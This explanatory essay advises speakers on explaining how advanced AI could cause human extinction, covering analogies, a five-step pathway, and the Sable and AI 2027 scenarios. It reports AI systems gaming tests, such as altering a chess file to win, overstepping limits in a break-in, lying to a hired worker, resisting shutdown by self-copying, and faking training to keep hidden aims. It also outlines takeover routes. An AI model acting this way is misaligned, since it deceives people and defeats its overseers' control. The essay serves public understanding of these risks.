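The best known is from March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On its 37th move in the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where strong players would not normally put one so early. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000, and it won the game. A speaker telling this story should add that Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely.

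AlphaGo learned partly from human games, so a listener may suspect that AI can't get far beyond what people already know. *AGI Ruin* answers this with the example of AlphaZero, which taught itself Go without human games and surpassed everything people had learned about it.

In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several AI models to win against the chess program Stockfish and gave them access to the computer the game was running on. Some of the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, altered the file that recorded the position so that Stockfish was losing, instead of trying to outplay it. The method was simple enough that a teenager might have thought of it. The case is useful because the models did what the instruction literally asked, in a way that the people giving it would not normally have meant.

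The 2026 proofs in mathematics used far more difficult methods. In October OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximately good answers to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, published that month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the construction was completely new. Experts had looked for a method for two decades and had not foreseen this one.

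The proof also shows that people can sometimes understand a method they did not foresee. A proof-checking program could verify every line, and Moshkovitz could say what was new. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, which helps anyone supervising a very capable system. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, whereas a business plan or a new molecule can have a hidden purpose that no program would flag.

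Each of these cases illustrates only part of the worry that a system could use a method beyond human ability to do people serious harm. The proof used a method experts hadn't found, but it did exactly what people wanted. Nobody wanted the system to alter the chess file, but doing so was well within human ability. The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious because it happened outside a game. A speaker who calls these cases previews of a takeover is claiming too much, but they are very good evidence against the belief that a computer does only what its makers had in mind.

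### When an analogy is fair

Critics often complain that the case for danger is a string of analogies. *More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the book "full of examples that don't quite make sense", though Collier also worries about superintelligent AI.

Collier criticizes a comparison between optimistic AI safety researchers and alchemists who announced grand principles for turning lead into gold. Collier replies that real alchemical texts of the period are painfully specific, and that Isaac Newton's work on alchemy sounds much like his physics. The more important criticism is that the comparison misses the actual disagreement, so even a thorough knowledge of alchemy wouldn't help a reader decide which side is right. The optimists expect AI to improve gradually enough for developers to learn from weaker systems, while the book says humanity gets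 only one real try.

An analogy is fair when it explains what a claim means. The slow-motion film helps a person understand what a large difference in speed would be like, but whether AI systems will have that advantage depends on facts about computers. A simple check is to restate the claim without the comparison and ask what supports it. "AI systems can already write a page in seconds" passes because anyone can time it, but "An AI would treat us as we treat ants" makes no claim once the comparison is removed.

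Besides explaining an idea, a real case can refute a claim that something never happens. Kokotajlo used the conquistadors this way, against the idea that a newcomer must be stronger than everyone else combined to take over. One real example is enough to refute such a claim if the history is right, but it doesn't show how likely the same thing is with AI.

The traveller to 1925, the conquistadors and the fast-thinking prisoners all assume, without showing, that an AI's goals would conflict with ours. If that assumption is wrong, they all fail, so adding more analogies like these doesn't provide independent evidence. When a listener finds a flaw in one, it is better for the speaker to drop it than to defend it: "You're right about Cortés, so forget him. My claim is that an AI could get people to work for it."

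### Ten minutes with a legislator

A legislator with no technical background may have only ten minutes between meetings. One participant in the discussion of *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* reports that policymakers who hear a very short argument tend to suggest making the AI think like a human, while others propose giving it a place on the team so that it won't feel the need to work against its operators. Both suggestions treat the AI as a kind of person, which stories about conquerors and gorillas encourage. The conquistador comparison also needs too many corrections to fit into ten minutes.

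The altered chess file is a better start. It is short and real, and the legislator's staff can check it that afternoon. The speaker might say, "Researchers told some AI models to win at chess. A few of them changed the file that recorded where the pieces were instead of playing better. Nobody was hurt, and it was only a test. But they did what they were told in a way that people hadn't meant."

Speed should come next, because legislators know how long governments take to respond. "Now imagine a much more capable system that thinks 100 times faster than we do. If your committee took three months to react to a problem, the system would have had 25 years to think about its next move. We'd be very slow opponents, although it would still have to wait for deliveries and experiments."

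This takes about two minutes and leaves eight for questions. If the legislator suggests making the AI think like a human, the speaker can answer that developers are trying to give it good goals but can't reliably look inside it to check whether they have succeeded. If the legislator objects that it all sounds far-fetched, the speaker can reply with the example of the listener in 1925. If the legislator asks what the system would physically do, the speaker should stop making comparisons and describe the steps.

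## Describing the steps from software to physical harm

When a legislator asks what the system would physically do, the easiest way to describe a pathway is to break "it kills us" into smaller claims. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suggests something similar. He found it useful to ask about better-defined events that could lead to a catastrophe, rather than try to predict the catastrophe directly.

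Unless a speaker describes the steps one at a time, listeners tend to picture everything the AI would need all at once and reject the whole story. In *What are the chances artificial intelligence will destroy humanity?*, a 2023 discussion on the Straight Dope message board, one participant complains that the AI in these stories has plans that never fail, endless money, unlimited henchmen and any weapon it wants, so it is "essentially a god". Some stories deserve this criticism. But an AI would need only enough money, enough helpers and a plan that could survive a few failures. A speaker who goes step by step can discuss how much money and help would be enough.

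Most pathways in which the AI itself is the danger have five links:

1. The system acts beyond its developers' control.
2. It gains money, computers and human helpers.
3. It acts in the physical world.
4. It withstands people's response.
5. It no longer needs people.

A listener may accept some of these and doubt others, and the speaker can then focus on those the listener doubts. All five assume a misaligned system.

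### Acting beyond its developers' control

A system does this when it uses its abilities or access for purposes its developers did not approve. A speaker needs no more detail than that, and can give the break-in at Hugging Face as a real example. It was serious enough that senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about it, according to Scripps News.

One reason for doubt is that the agents were arguably being obedient. Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a journalist's replies to readers, points out that the agents had been told to pass a test and were doing so, and warns against attributing intentions to them. That is a fair point about motive, but an obedient agent that breaks into another company's computers has still gone beyond what its developers would allow. A stronger objection is that the break-in was discovered, whereas most pathways need a system that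 goes unnoticed or that people can't stop once they notice it.

### Gaining money, computers and helpers

An AI that can do the work of a skilled person at a computer can earn what that person earns. It could use the money to rent more computers and pay people to do things for it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky suggests that it could recruit people by deceiving or threatening them, or by honestly promising to treat them better once it was in charge. Many helpers would not need to know that they were working for an AI.

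A small example comes from a safety test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in 2023. The model had to get past a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test shows that an AI can get a person's help by lying, but because researchers helped the model, it doesn't show that an AI could run such a scheme by itself. People also take advice from AI systems without being deceived. Thomas Larsen, who told CNN the story of the tricked scientist, pointed to a recent Anthropic report on researchers who use its model Claude for help with work on viruses and toxins.

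Doing this on a large scale without anyone finding out is much harder. Banks check who their customers are, few companies rent out large numbers of the best chips, and at least one of thousands of helpers will probably talk. A speaker can reply that an AI working through ordinary businesses would have to hide only its purpose, since the payments would look normal. That makes secrecy easier, but someone still has to own the businesses and sign for things.

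### How can a program act without a body?

People ask how software could cause physical harm so often that Yudkowsky and Soares address the question in their book, according to *We'd Lose*, the web page for its sixth chapter. A program can act through people and machines, much as a general can win a battle without firing a shot. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine another planet with a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even without any physical contact.

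Software already controls machines that kill. Grace Huckins notes in MIT Technology Review that drones equipped with AI have killed people in Ukraine. People built those drones and sent them to war, so these cases show what AI can do with machines that people give it.

The best-known example from biology, the 16 new viruses that Toby Walsh mentioned, is easy to misdescribe. The viruses come from *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, a September 2025 paper by Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University. The researchers used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. These 16 infect *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, and do not infect people. The models' developers had deliberately left out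 of the training data viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

A speaker can say, "AI has designed working viruses that infect bacteria, and scientists made them in a laboratory," but it would be misleading to say that AI has already designed a new disease. The work also doesn't show whether an AI could get a virus made without willing and competent people. Soares told CNN that a self-improving AI might use an automated biological laboratory rather than trick a human. But the AI would still have to take over such a laboratory or get one built. Eric Xing's objection that biological work usually fails when any one condition is wrong also applies to robots. The doubt about whether an AI could manage without people is strongest today, when almost every physical task needs a person at some point, and will weaken if robots take over more of those tasks.

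### Why wouldn't we switch it off?

People would probably try to switch off a dangerous system. To succeed, they would have to notice the danger, agree about it, find every copy that mattered and be able to manage without the system. A speaker who lists these conditions gives a better answer than one who says that a superintelligence would obviously prevent the shutdown.

It may be hard to notice the danger if the system behaves well until it can win. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks on their government until they see a chance to act together. He expects some warning signs, but points out that a country can go from unrest to civil war quite quickly. The Hindustan Times article reports that some models have already tried to avoid being switched off in laboratory tests, for example by attempting to copy themselves to another server.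 Researchers caught this behaviour in tests designed to look for it.

Even people who see the danger may hesitate to switch off an AI because of the damage a shutdown would do. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. That was an accident that didn't involve AI, and engineers had a fix within hours. Switching off an AI that ran much of the economy would do more damage, and a government acting alone might fear that its rivals would keep their systems running.

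The main reason to doubt this step is that advanced AI runs on large numbers of specialised chips, which need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of being unplugged would make life harder for hostile AIs, but replies that their computers might officially belong to human allies, or to companies that believe the systems are working normally. Whether that would be enough depends on how much computing power the AI needs and how well people have prepared. The AI would be more likely to fail at this step if governments knew where the chips were and had practised doing without them, which legislators can help bring about.

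### Why would it destroy the people it depends on?

A sensible AI would not kill everyone, at least while it still depended on people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that if everyone suddenly died in a world like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too. Nobody would be left to run the power stations or replace broken chips.

If the AI needs to survive, a story about a deadly plague is incomplete unless machines also learn, before the plague or soon after it, to mine, manufacture, repair and generate power without people. Speakers who want to keep the story short tend to leave this part out, though automating the economy may well be harder than killing people.

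Machines already make other machines on a small scale. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years run factories where robots build robots, and they can work for weeks with nobody on the factory floor. But people supply the parts and electricity, repair what breaks and buy the robots. Making advanced chips takes thousands of specialised suppliers, and nobody has come close to automating all of them. Of the steps from software to physical harm, machines making machines without human help is the furthest from anything that has happened. When a reader asked Formosa Deportiva's journalists whether an AI could maintain itself after wiping out humanity, one replied that it might someday take over enough power plants, chip factories and robots, but recommended looking for an answer in science fiction rather than news articles.

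A listener may then ask why an AI that no longer needed people would bother to kill them. *But why would the AI kill us?* repeats the answer about resources, using the energy stored in living things as an example. The argument is weaker if the system cares about people even slightly, because it might give up very little by leaving them a small share of the world's resources. This answer therefore depends on the AI's goals, as does the rest of the argument about motive.

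The objection from AI Impacts also applies only to an AI that plans well and aims to survive. A system might misjudge how much it needed people, or pursue a goal that didn't require its own survival. Humanity could then die out even though the system wouldn't last either. A speaker who describes this scenario has to explain how a system clever enough to overcome humanity could fail to protect its own future.

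### Who, if anyone, intends the killing

These five links describe harm by an AI with goals of its own, but people could also die because of AI in other ways. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a set of stories to answer the question "But how?". Andrew Critch is the researcher who showed people the slow-motion film, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. The paper sorts events in which all or almost all people die by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who.

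That gives five categories: nobody, states, institutions such as companies, individuals, and AI itself. A story that fits more than one goes in the first that fits. An intention to kill only some people counts even if nearly everyone dies as a result, much as the law treats a murderer who also kills bystanders.

In the story about states, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a line, and a small violation escalates into a world war. The story about companies starts with a robotics firm in an armed conflict with its own government and ends with another firm releasing a disease in the hope of bargaining for its safety. In the story about individuals, extremists rehearse their attack in a simulated world until it works. In the story about AI, two systems take control with the help of human supporters, keep the survivors comfortable while they build an economy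 that doesn't need people, and then use all living things as raw material.

In the story least like a film, nobody intends to kill anyone. Companies use AI for correspondence, and then cheap humanoid robots become common. People make friends with the robots, and many come to believe the robots deserve rights. Some countries grant them rights and eventually let AI systems stand for office, where they do well. By 2030 robots are joining the workforce as legal persons, and they soon do almost all paid work. They also become most of the world's consumers and voters. Farmland is worth more under solar panels than under crops, so people run short of food. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes. Most starve within a few years after the world gives up farming.

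This story explains well why nobody switches the system off, because each step looks reasonable or even generous at the time, and no single moment calls for it. The ending is the weak point, because hungry people would have many years to change the law, and states have usually protected their food supply even when it was unprofitable. The story also has machines kill violent protesters "as pests", so the harm isn't entirely unintended, though most people die of hunger. The dates already look too early, but they matter less than the order of events.

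The taxonomy helps a speaker find out what a listener is picturing. Someone worried about terrorists with a chatbot will want different safeguards from someone worried about a disobedient superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, similarly lists a takeover by AI, a takeover by whoever controls the AI, and new weapons such as drone swarms as distinct challenges. A speaker asked about superintelligence should say who would decide to cause the harm before describing the weapon.

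### Comparing the families of pathway

The weapon matters too, because each makes some links easy to believe and others hard.

| Family | How the harm happens | What makes it believable | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | A new disease spreads faster than people can respond | Diseases spread without an army | Someone has to make and release it, and isolated people may survive |
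| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Power, water or payments stop working | People already carry out such attacks | Engineers can repair the damage, so extinction is unlikely |
| Automated industry and armies | Machines that people built and armed stop obeying them | Companies and governments want more automation | It takes years and happens in plain view |
| War between states | An AI deceives or provokes nuclear powers into fighting | The weapons already exist | Many people would probably survive, and the AI could lose its own power and chips |
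| Gradual loss of control | People hand over decisions until they can't take them back | Each step is convenient | People have many chances to stop |

Disease gets the most attention, partly because it could kill many people quickly. Huckins and the journalist in Formosa Deportiva both cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, but they draw opposite lessons from it. In the Halk TV version of the MIT Technology Review answers, Huckins asks what the cult would have done with a tool that could produce an exceptionally deadly and contagious disease. Defenders would have to protect against every possible weapon, while an attacker would need only one that worked. The journalist points out that the cult did try biological weapons and failed to kill large numbers of people with them. In the journalist's view, practical problems have prevented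 such attacks, rather than a shortage of deadly designs.

A better weapon design doesn't solve the practical problems, but an AI might also help with those. Aum Shinrikyo's attacks involved people using a weapon, so they are little evidence of whether an AI would seek one. An AI that relied on disease alone would also have no one left to maintain it.

A cyberattack is the easiest route to physical harm to believe and the least likely to kill everyone. Even Will Douglas Heaven, who rejects the extinction stories, says that an attack on critical infrastructure by a swarm of AI agents no longer seems as far-fetched as it once did. A cyberattack works better in an explanation as one step in a longer chain, for example by confusing people's response, than as the whole explanation. War between states is also incomplete as an explanation, because although the AI would need to persuade or deceive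 only a few leaders, the war would destroy much of what the AI needed.

A scenario built on automated industry and armies is the best choice for a speaker who has to explain how everyone could die without any human wanting it. The machines that do the harm would also let the AI manage without people, so the speaker doesn't have to explain that separately. But the scenario unfolds slowly, so a listener can fairly object that people would see it happening. The speaker then has to reply by talking about competition and dependence rather than secrecy.

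Gradual loss of control could happen without an attack and perhaps without a hostile system, but people could go on living comfortably for a long time afterward. An account of how it leads to extinction has to include a further step, such as the loss of farmland in Critch and Tsimerman's version. The objection that laws, protests and slow-moving institutions could get in the way is also stronger against gradual scenarios than against a sudden attack.

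### Ordinary means or microscopic machines

Karnofsky's essay and Yudkowsky's best-known example are both meant to show that AI could defeat humanity, but they rest on very different assumptions. Karnofsky's argument works even if AI is only about as capable as people. He sets aside why the systems would turn against us and asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" they all did.

Karnofsky's main point is that whoever trains the first human-level AI system can immediately run a great many copies of it, because training a system usually takes far more computing power than running one. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The training computers could then provide 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years, which is enough for roughly 300 million copies to work for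 one year. That is more than 100 times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and could research how to run more copies on each one.

The result depends on the ratio of two very uncertain numbers. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, there would be three million copies, closer to the size of the armed forces than to the population of a large country. Three million tireless experts who could work together would still be formidable. But the argument assumes that they would work together against people, and Karnofsky says little about how they would come to agree. He does consider a world that allows only a few AIs to run, which he thinks might be even more dangerous, because an AI that escaped would have plenty of spare computing power and little competition for it.

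Karnofsky also argues that anyone who accepts that AI could defeat us should be worried, whatever its motives turn out to be. That is a reasonable argument for caution, since few things on Earth could end civilisation if they tried, but it isn't evidence that AI would try.

Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* has far fewer steps. A superintelligence with internet access gets people to unwittingly make the first parts of a new kind of microscopic machine. The machines build more machines, and everyone dies at once without knowing there was a conflict. He calls this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better. He chose it because researchers have analysed in some detail what such machines could physically do. The example also answers the question about the AI's dependence on people, because the AI gets its own factories.

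In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the idea by pointing to living things. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves and can double in number in less than a day. Every cell contains ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, so a general-purpose microscopic factory already exists. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good designer could do much better than evolution, which can only make small changes to what is already there. For example, the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs all the way down the neck and back up, a detour of several metres that no engineer would choose.

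This is good evidence that such machines are possible, but weaker evidence that an AI could invent them quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers may not be able to build everything that is physically possible. They also cite the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that all the information in the world's books would fit into a speck of dust. His calculation has turned out to be remarkably close, but after more than 60 years of work by a huge industry, a memory card still holds only about a fifty-seventh as much, in a larger space. The example supports Feynman's view of the limits and suggests how long it can take to approach them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AI could do the same work far faster.

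titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, examined the version of the idea in which the machines consist of diamond-like material. titotal, a physicist who simulates matter at this scale, looked at how far the research had got, what problems it had run into and how much AI might speed it up. In a discussion of the post, titotal stressed that it was an investigation of one proposed method and not a refutation of AI risk as a whole. That is the right way to read it. Disproving Yudkowsky's example would remove one route, and Karnofsky's argument would be unaffected.

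Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar concession in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*. They call the exact technologies in their book's story speculative, but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would come close to the limits of physics. This applies the earlier argument about results and methods to engineering. The argument is weaker here because nobody has seen a superintelligence do engineering.

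One advantage of Yudkowsky's example with a general audience is that it doesn't sound like a fair fight. People who hear about robots and drones tend to imagine a war film that the humans win, and he wants them to understand that there might be no battle. But to follow the example, they have to accept both an unfamiliar technology and an unfamiliar kind of mind. Many will conclude that the whole danger depends on tiny robots, and a listener who knows some chemistry may spend the rest of the conversation discussing whether they could work.

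Karnofsky's version uses familiar things, such as money, computers, employees and weapons, so a listener can repeat it. It is slower and gives people a chance to respond at every step, which makes it easier to challenge and is a good reason to start with it. The speaker can then add, "A system much smarter than us might also invent something faster, but my argument doesn't depend on that."

### "No AI could do this now"

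In an article that MIT Technology Review first published in English on 18 September 2026, Heaven wrote that there is no situation outside apocalyptic fiction in which AI could kill everyone. His objection applies to ordinary means of killing as much as to microscopic machines. Business Today paraphrases him as saying that present-day AI capabilities offer no realistic pathway to that outcome.

The paraphrase makes a narrower claim than Heaven did, and a speaker should agree with it. No existing system could complete all five links, and the International AI Safety Report reached much the same conclusion about loss of control. Heaven's broader complaint, that the stories ignore where the technology is heading, is a forecast and needs evidence just as the stories do. Some links already have small real examples, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the hired worker in OpenAI's test. Others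 have none, and having examples of some links doesn't mean that systems are partway to completing the whole chain.

Huckins, answering the same readers, also thinks it unlikely that AI will kill everyone. But Huckins notes that the pessimists' predictions about AI's abilities, and about how hard it would be to make AI behave as people want, have been uncomfortably accurate in recent years. Huckins considers this reason enough to take their worst predictions seriously, though it doesn't mean those predictions will come true.

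An honest reply to the objection might be, "You're right, nothing that exists today could do this. I'm talking about much more capable systems, and running an economy without people looks like the most distant step. If robots stay as limited as they are now, this pathway doesn't work."

### How much detail to give

Explaining how something could kill people can help someone who wants to kill people. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads. A public explanation should name the kind of harm and the weak point, but leave out the particular agents, methods and steps.

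For disease, a speaker might say, "An AI could help create a disease that spreads widely before doctors recognise it. The hard part would be making and releasing it, so it helps if suppliers check who is ordering dangerous material and hospitals watch for unusual outbreaks." The listener can repeat the mechanism and see where to object. Naming the disease wouldn't help with either, but it might help a dangerous person get started. When explaining an attack on a power grid, a speaker can likewise leave out any flaw in the grid's software and discuss whether engineers could run the grid by hand.

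Critch and Tsimerman mostly keep to this level. The robotics company in their scenario makes a biological weapon, but readers learn only that it uses public information and its own robots. They deliberately leave out solutions, because choosing one means deciding who should hold power over AI. A speaker to a general audience is better off mentioning some, since a weak point in the chain is usually also a possible safeguard, and people who hear only about the harm may conclude that nothing can be done.

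A detail isn't necessarily safe to include just because someone has already published it. Facts that are harmless when scattered can become useful to an attacker when someone collects them and puts them in order, as a clear explanation does. A detail should stay out if a reasonable listener would understand the claim just as easily without it.

If a speaker withholds technical details, a sceptic may hear another version of "we can't know". The speaker should say openly what they are leaving out and why: "I won't go into how someone would make it. You can still ask me whether an AI could get it made, and I think that's the weakest part of the story." Legislators who need the details can ask government specialists in a private briefing.

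### A chain in about 150 words

This example uses automated industry and armies:

> A company develops an AI that outperforms its best staff, and soon copies of it work for thousands of businesses. Training has given it a goal nobody intended, and it begins to use its access to pursue that goal. It earns money, rents computers and hires people through ordinary firms, so few of those people know they work for an AI. Rival governments, afraid of falling behind, let it run their factories, mines and drones. Some officials notice odd behaviour and want to switch it off, but by then hospitals, food deliveries and armies depend on it, and no country wants to go first. The AI waits several years, until its machines can build and repair one another and produce their own electricity. It then stops taking orders. It covers farmland with power plants and factories, and its drones stop anyone who interferes.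 Most people die of hunger, and the AI has no reason to save the rest.

| Words in the story | Link | Nearest real event | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| "purposes nobody approved" | Acting beyond its developers' control | The break-in at Hugging Face | Monitoring might catch it early |
| "earns money, rents computers and hires people" | Gaining resources | GPT-4's lie to a hired worker | Banks, suppliers or helpers might report it |
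| "factories, mines and drones" | Acting in the physical world | Drones with AI in Ukraine | Governments could keep people in control of weapons |
| "no country wants to go first" | Withstanding a response | The CrowdStrike failure, which showed the cost of losing software | Countries could prepare backups and agree on a shutdown in advance |
| "build and repair one another" | No longer needing people | Fanuc's robot factories | Nobody has automated a whole supply chain |

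The real events make individual steps easier to believe, but none of them shows that one step would lead to the next. "A goal nobody intended" is an assumption the story doesn't support, and "several years" is a guess. The farmland and the drones help the listener picture the ending, and a speaker should be ready to drop those details.

The story also treats all the copies as one agent. It becomes less convincing if the copies don't cooperate, or if rival governments use different systems that expose one another.

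Other listeners will say that no government would give a machine control of its army. The speaker can ask what would stop a government from doing so if its rivals had already done it and were winning. If the listener suggests a treaty, or a law that keeps people in charge of weapons, the speaker should acknowledge that this is a good answer. It would break this chain at the third link, though an AI that caused harm through disease would not need the army.

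## Writing a full scenario

A 150-word chain can show how one step leads to the next, but it leaves out who the people are, what they notice and why they act as they do. A scenario follows one pathway in detail, as a dated or ordered story, so it has to include these things. The writer must choose when the story starts, how capable the system is, how fast events move, how careful the people are, how many routes to show and how the story ends. Two scenarios from 2025 are useful examples because their writers have explained many of these choices.

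The middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarises in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. A company, Galvanic, runs Sable on all its computers for sixteen hours to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems. Galvanic has trained Sable not to try to escape, but during the run its reasoning develops into a form that the training doesn't cover. Sable then answers the problems in a way that will make the next round of training preserve its new aims. After Galvanic releases a version to the public, copies of Sable contact one another, steal the full model and run it on rented computers. The copies also steal cryptocurrency, recruit people and sabotage rival companies.

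Sable still needs people to keep its computers running, so it doesn't kill everyone at this point. It releases a disease whose victims later develop cancer. People give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures, and they use AI to replace the workers who have fallen ill. Sable eventually has enough computing power to make itself superintelligent. Everyone then dies, either because Sable kills them directly or because its factories overheat the planet.

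The other scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (AI Futures Project, April 2025). Eli Lifland, a co-author, describes the plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). At a fictional American company, OpenBrain, AI systems speed up AI research and, during 2027, become able to do all of it. China steals one of the models, which makes the race between the two countries closer. OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and someone leaks a memo about this to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

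The reader then picks an ending. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, the AI designs successors that share its own aims, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few extra months to switch to a safer design, and people end up with an AI that does what they intended.

### When it starts and what the system can do

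Both stories begin close to the present. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the If Anyone Builds It website that they chose the earliest possible start because it was easier to write, not because they are sure the danger is that near. With a later start, they would have had to invent the years in between, which would have distracted readers and given them more to doubt. They also left out the kind of strange details they expect in the real future, which is why they call the story more plausible and less realistic.

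They also sketch three other ways the story could have begun. Researchers might find a much better way for AI to learn or remember. Progress might stall for years until someone tinkering with the methods finds a new algorithm. Or there might be no breakthrough, and AI would gradually take on more of the economy until, on an ordinary day, the systems could push people aside if they acted together.

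The disadvantage of an early start is that readers may mistake the date for the main claim. *AI 2027* has its date in the title, and a note added in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year for such AI in the underlying forecasts, but that a later arrival had been more likely than not. A writer who wants readers to treat the date loosely should probably keep it out of the title.

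Sable has three abilities that no AI had when the book came out. It remembers what it learns, it reasons in long strings of numbers instead of words, and it gets more intelligent as it runs on more machines, which the book calls parallel scaling. It has over a trillion thoughts in sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. If each were worth one English word, a person thinking for sixteen hours a day would need 14,000 years to think that many.

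Alexander calls parallel scaling a deus ex machina. In his view, it turns a story about many AI systems improving over several years into one about a single system that becomes dangerous at a particular moment, which is the story Yudkowsky and Soares believe. He argues that if they think such a discovery is likely, they should have spent more time defending that claim, and that otherwise it is hard to see why the scenario includes the discovery.

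The video team at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, left parallel scaling out of its own version of Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the team's changes. The team had 40 minutes to tell the story and explain the book's main arguments, so it simplified some parts, such as by cutting most of the mathematical problems and the later waves of the pandemic. Other changes made Sable more like today's language models. The video's Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies rather than one enormous mind, and retrains itself directly instead of subtly influencing the company's training. The team wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough, though it did not consider the book's choices unrealistic.

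This is a better choice for a sceptical audience, because the writer no longer has to defend an imaginary discovery. It also means explaining how separate copies of the system manage to cooperate and, since the system reasons in words that people can read, why nobody read its notes in time.

The page accompanying the video, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists real sources for many elements of the plot, including systems that resist shutdown and systems that notice they are being tested. It also links to several critiques of the book. Other storytellers could easily list their sources too, which lets viewers check the individual steps, though not whether they would all happen together.

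### How fast events move

Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately told a slow story because they thought readers would find a sudden change harder to believe. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on their book's website, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable would then have become superintelligent almost at once, and the story could have skipped from its first chapter to its last. They consider this entirely plausible, and compare it to the morning in August 1945 when most people first learned that atomic bombs existed.

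Real events don't have to seem plausible to readers, as a scenario does. In 2025, the company xAI launched an anime companion and won a contract with the US Department of Defense around the time its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler, which readers would probably have rejected as a plot.

Lifland describes a related problem, which is that a story becomes too normal if the writer always picks the most likely event. If there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens, leaving it out will look sensible every month, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has this fault and should have included more strange events, although each one would have given critics an easy target.

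The pace also has to fit what the AI needs. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but the killing comes more than two years later. Lifland explains that the AI is in no hurry and first makes sure it could survive without people.

### How careful the people are

If the people in a scenario do nothing sensible, it shows only that foolish people can lose. In the notes to *Part II* of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they made Galvanic fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable". The company forbids Sable to improve itself, has a smaller AI watch it and plans to release only a weaker version. Galvanic still isn't careful enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares say this is partly because they think real companies wouldn't be.

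Alexander thinks they solved a problem that no longer exists. Around 2005, people told Yudkowsky that nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, so a story needed an ingenious escape. Now companies routinely connect their systems to the internet and compete to give them more work. Alexander prefers the duller plot of *AI 2027*, in which people hand over the economy because it makes economic sense. He calls Sable's story "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi" and complains that every twist, from the stolen cryptocurrency to the people who think Sable is their boyfriend, gives readers another chance to say it sounds crazy.

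Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is hardly neutral, but his advice is sound. A dramatic escape is worth including only if the listener believes that people would keep a dangerous system locked up. If the listener already uses AI at work, the scenario doesn't need an escape, and including one adds a claim to defend.

### How many routes, and which ending

Someone who reads a single story may think the danger depends on its plot. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against this in *One Extinction Scenario*, where they say the story isn't a prediction. They would have liked to write ten stories, or a hundred, but had no room. Instead, at many of Sable's decisions, they mention several options and have it take one. Near the end, for example, Sable needs a way to manage without people and will use robot factories or microscopic machines, whichever is ready first.

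Describing several routes to harm helps with a listener who keeps trying to block one method at a time. But every route depends on the system having the same aims, so a listener who doubts it would have them has no reason to worry more about five routes than about one.

Another approach is to write a set of scenarios from the start. The Centre for Future Generations, a European institute, did this through a structured process, and independent experts gave feedback on its drafts. A set is useful to governments, which have to prepare for more than one future, but it is a long answer for someone who has only asked how AI could kill people.

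*AI 2027* has two endings. The team finished the race ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same starting point. Lifland says they wanted to show which decisions made the difference, and worried that a single ending would make them look too confident.

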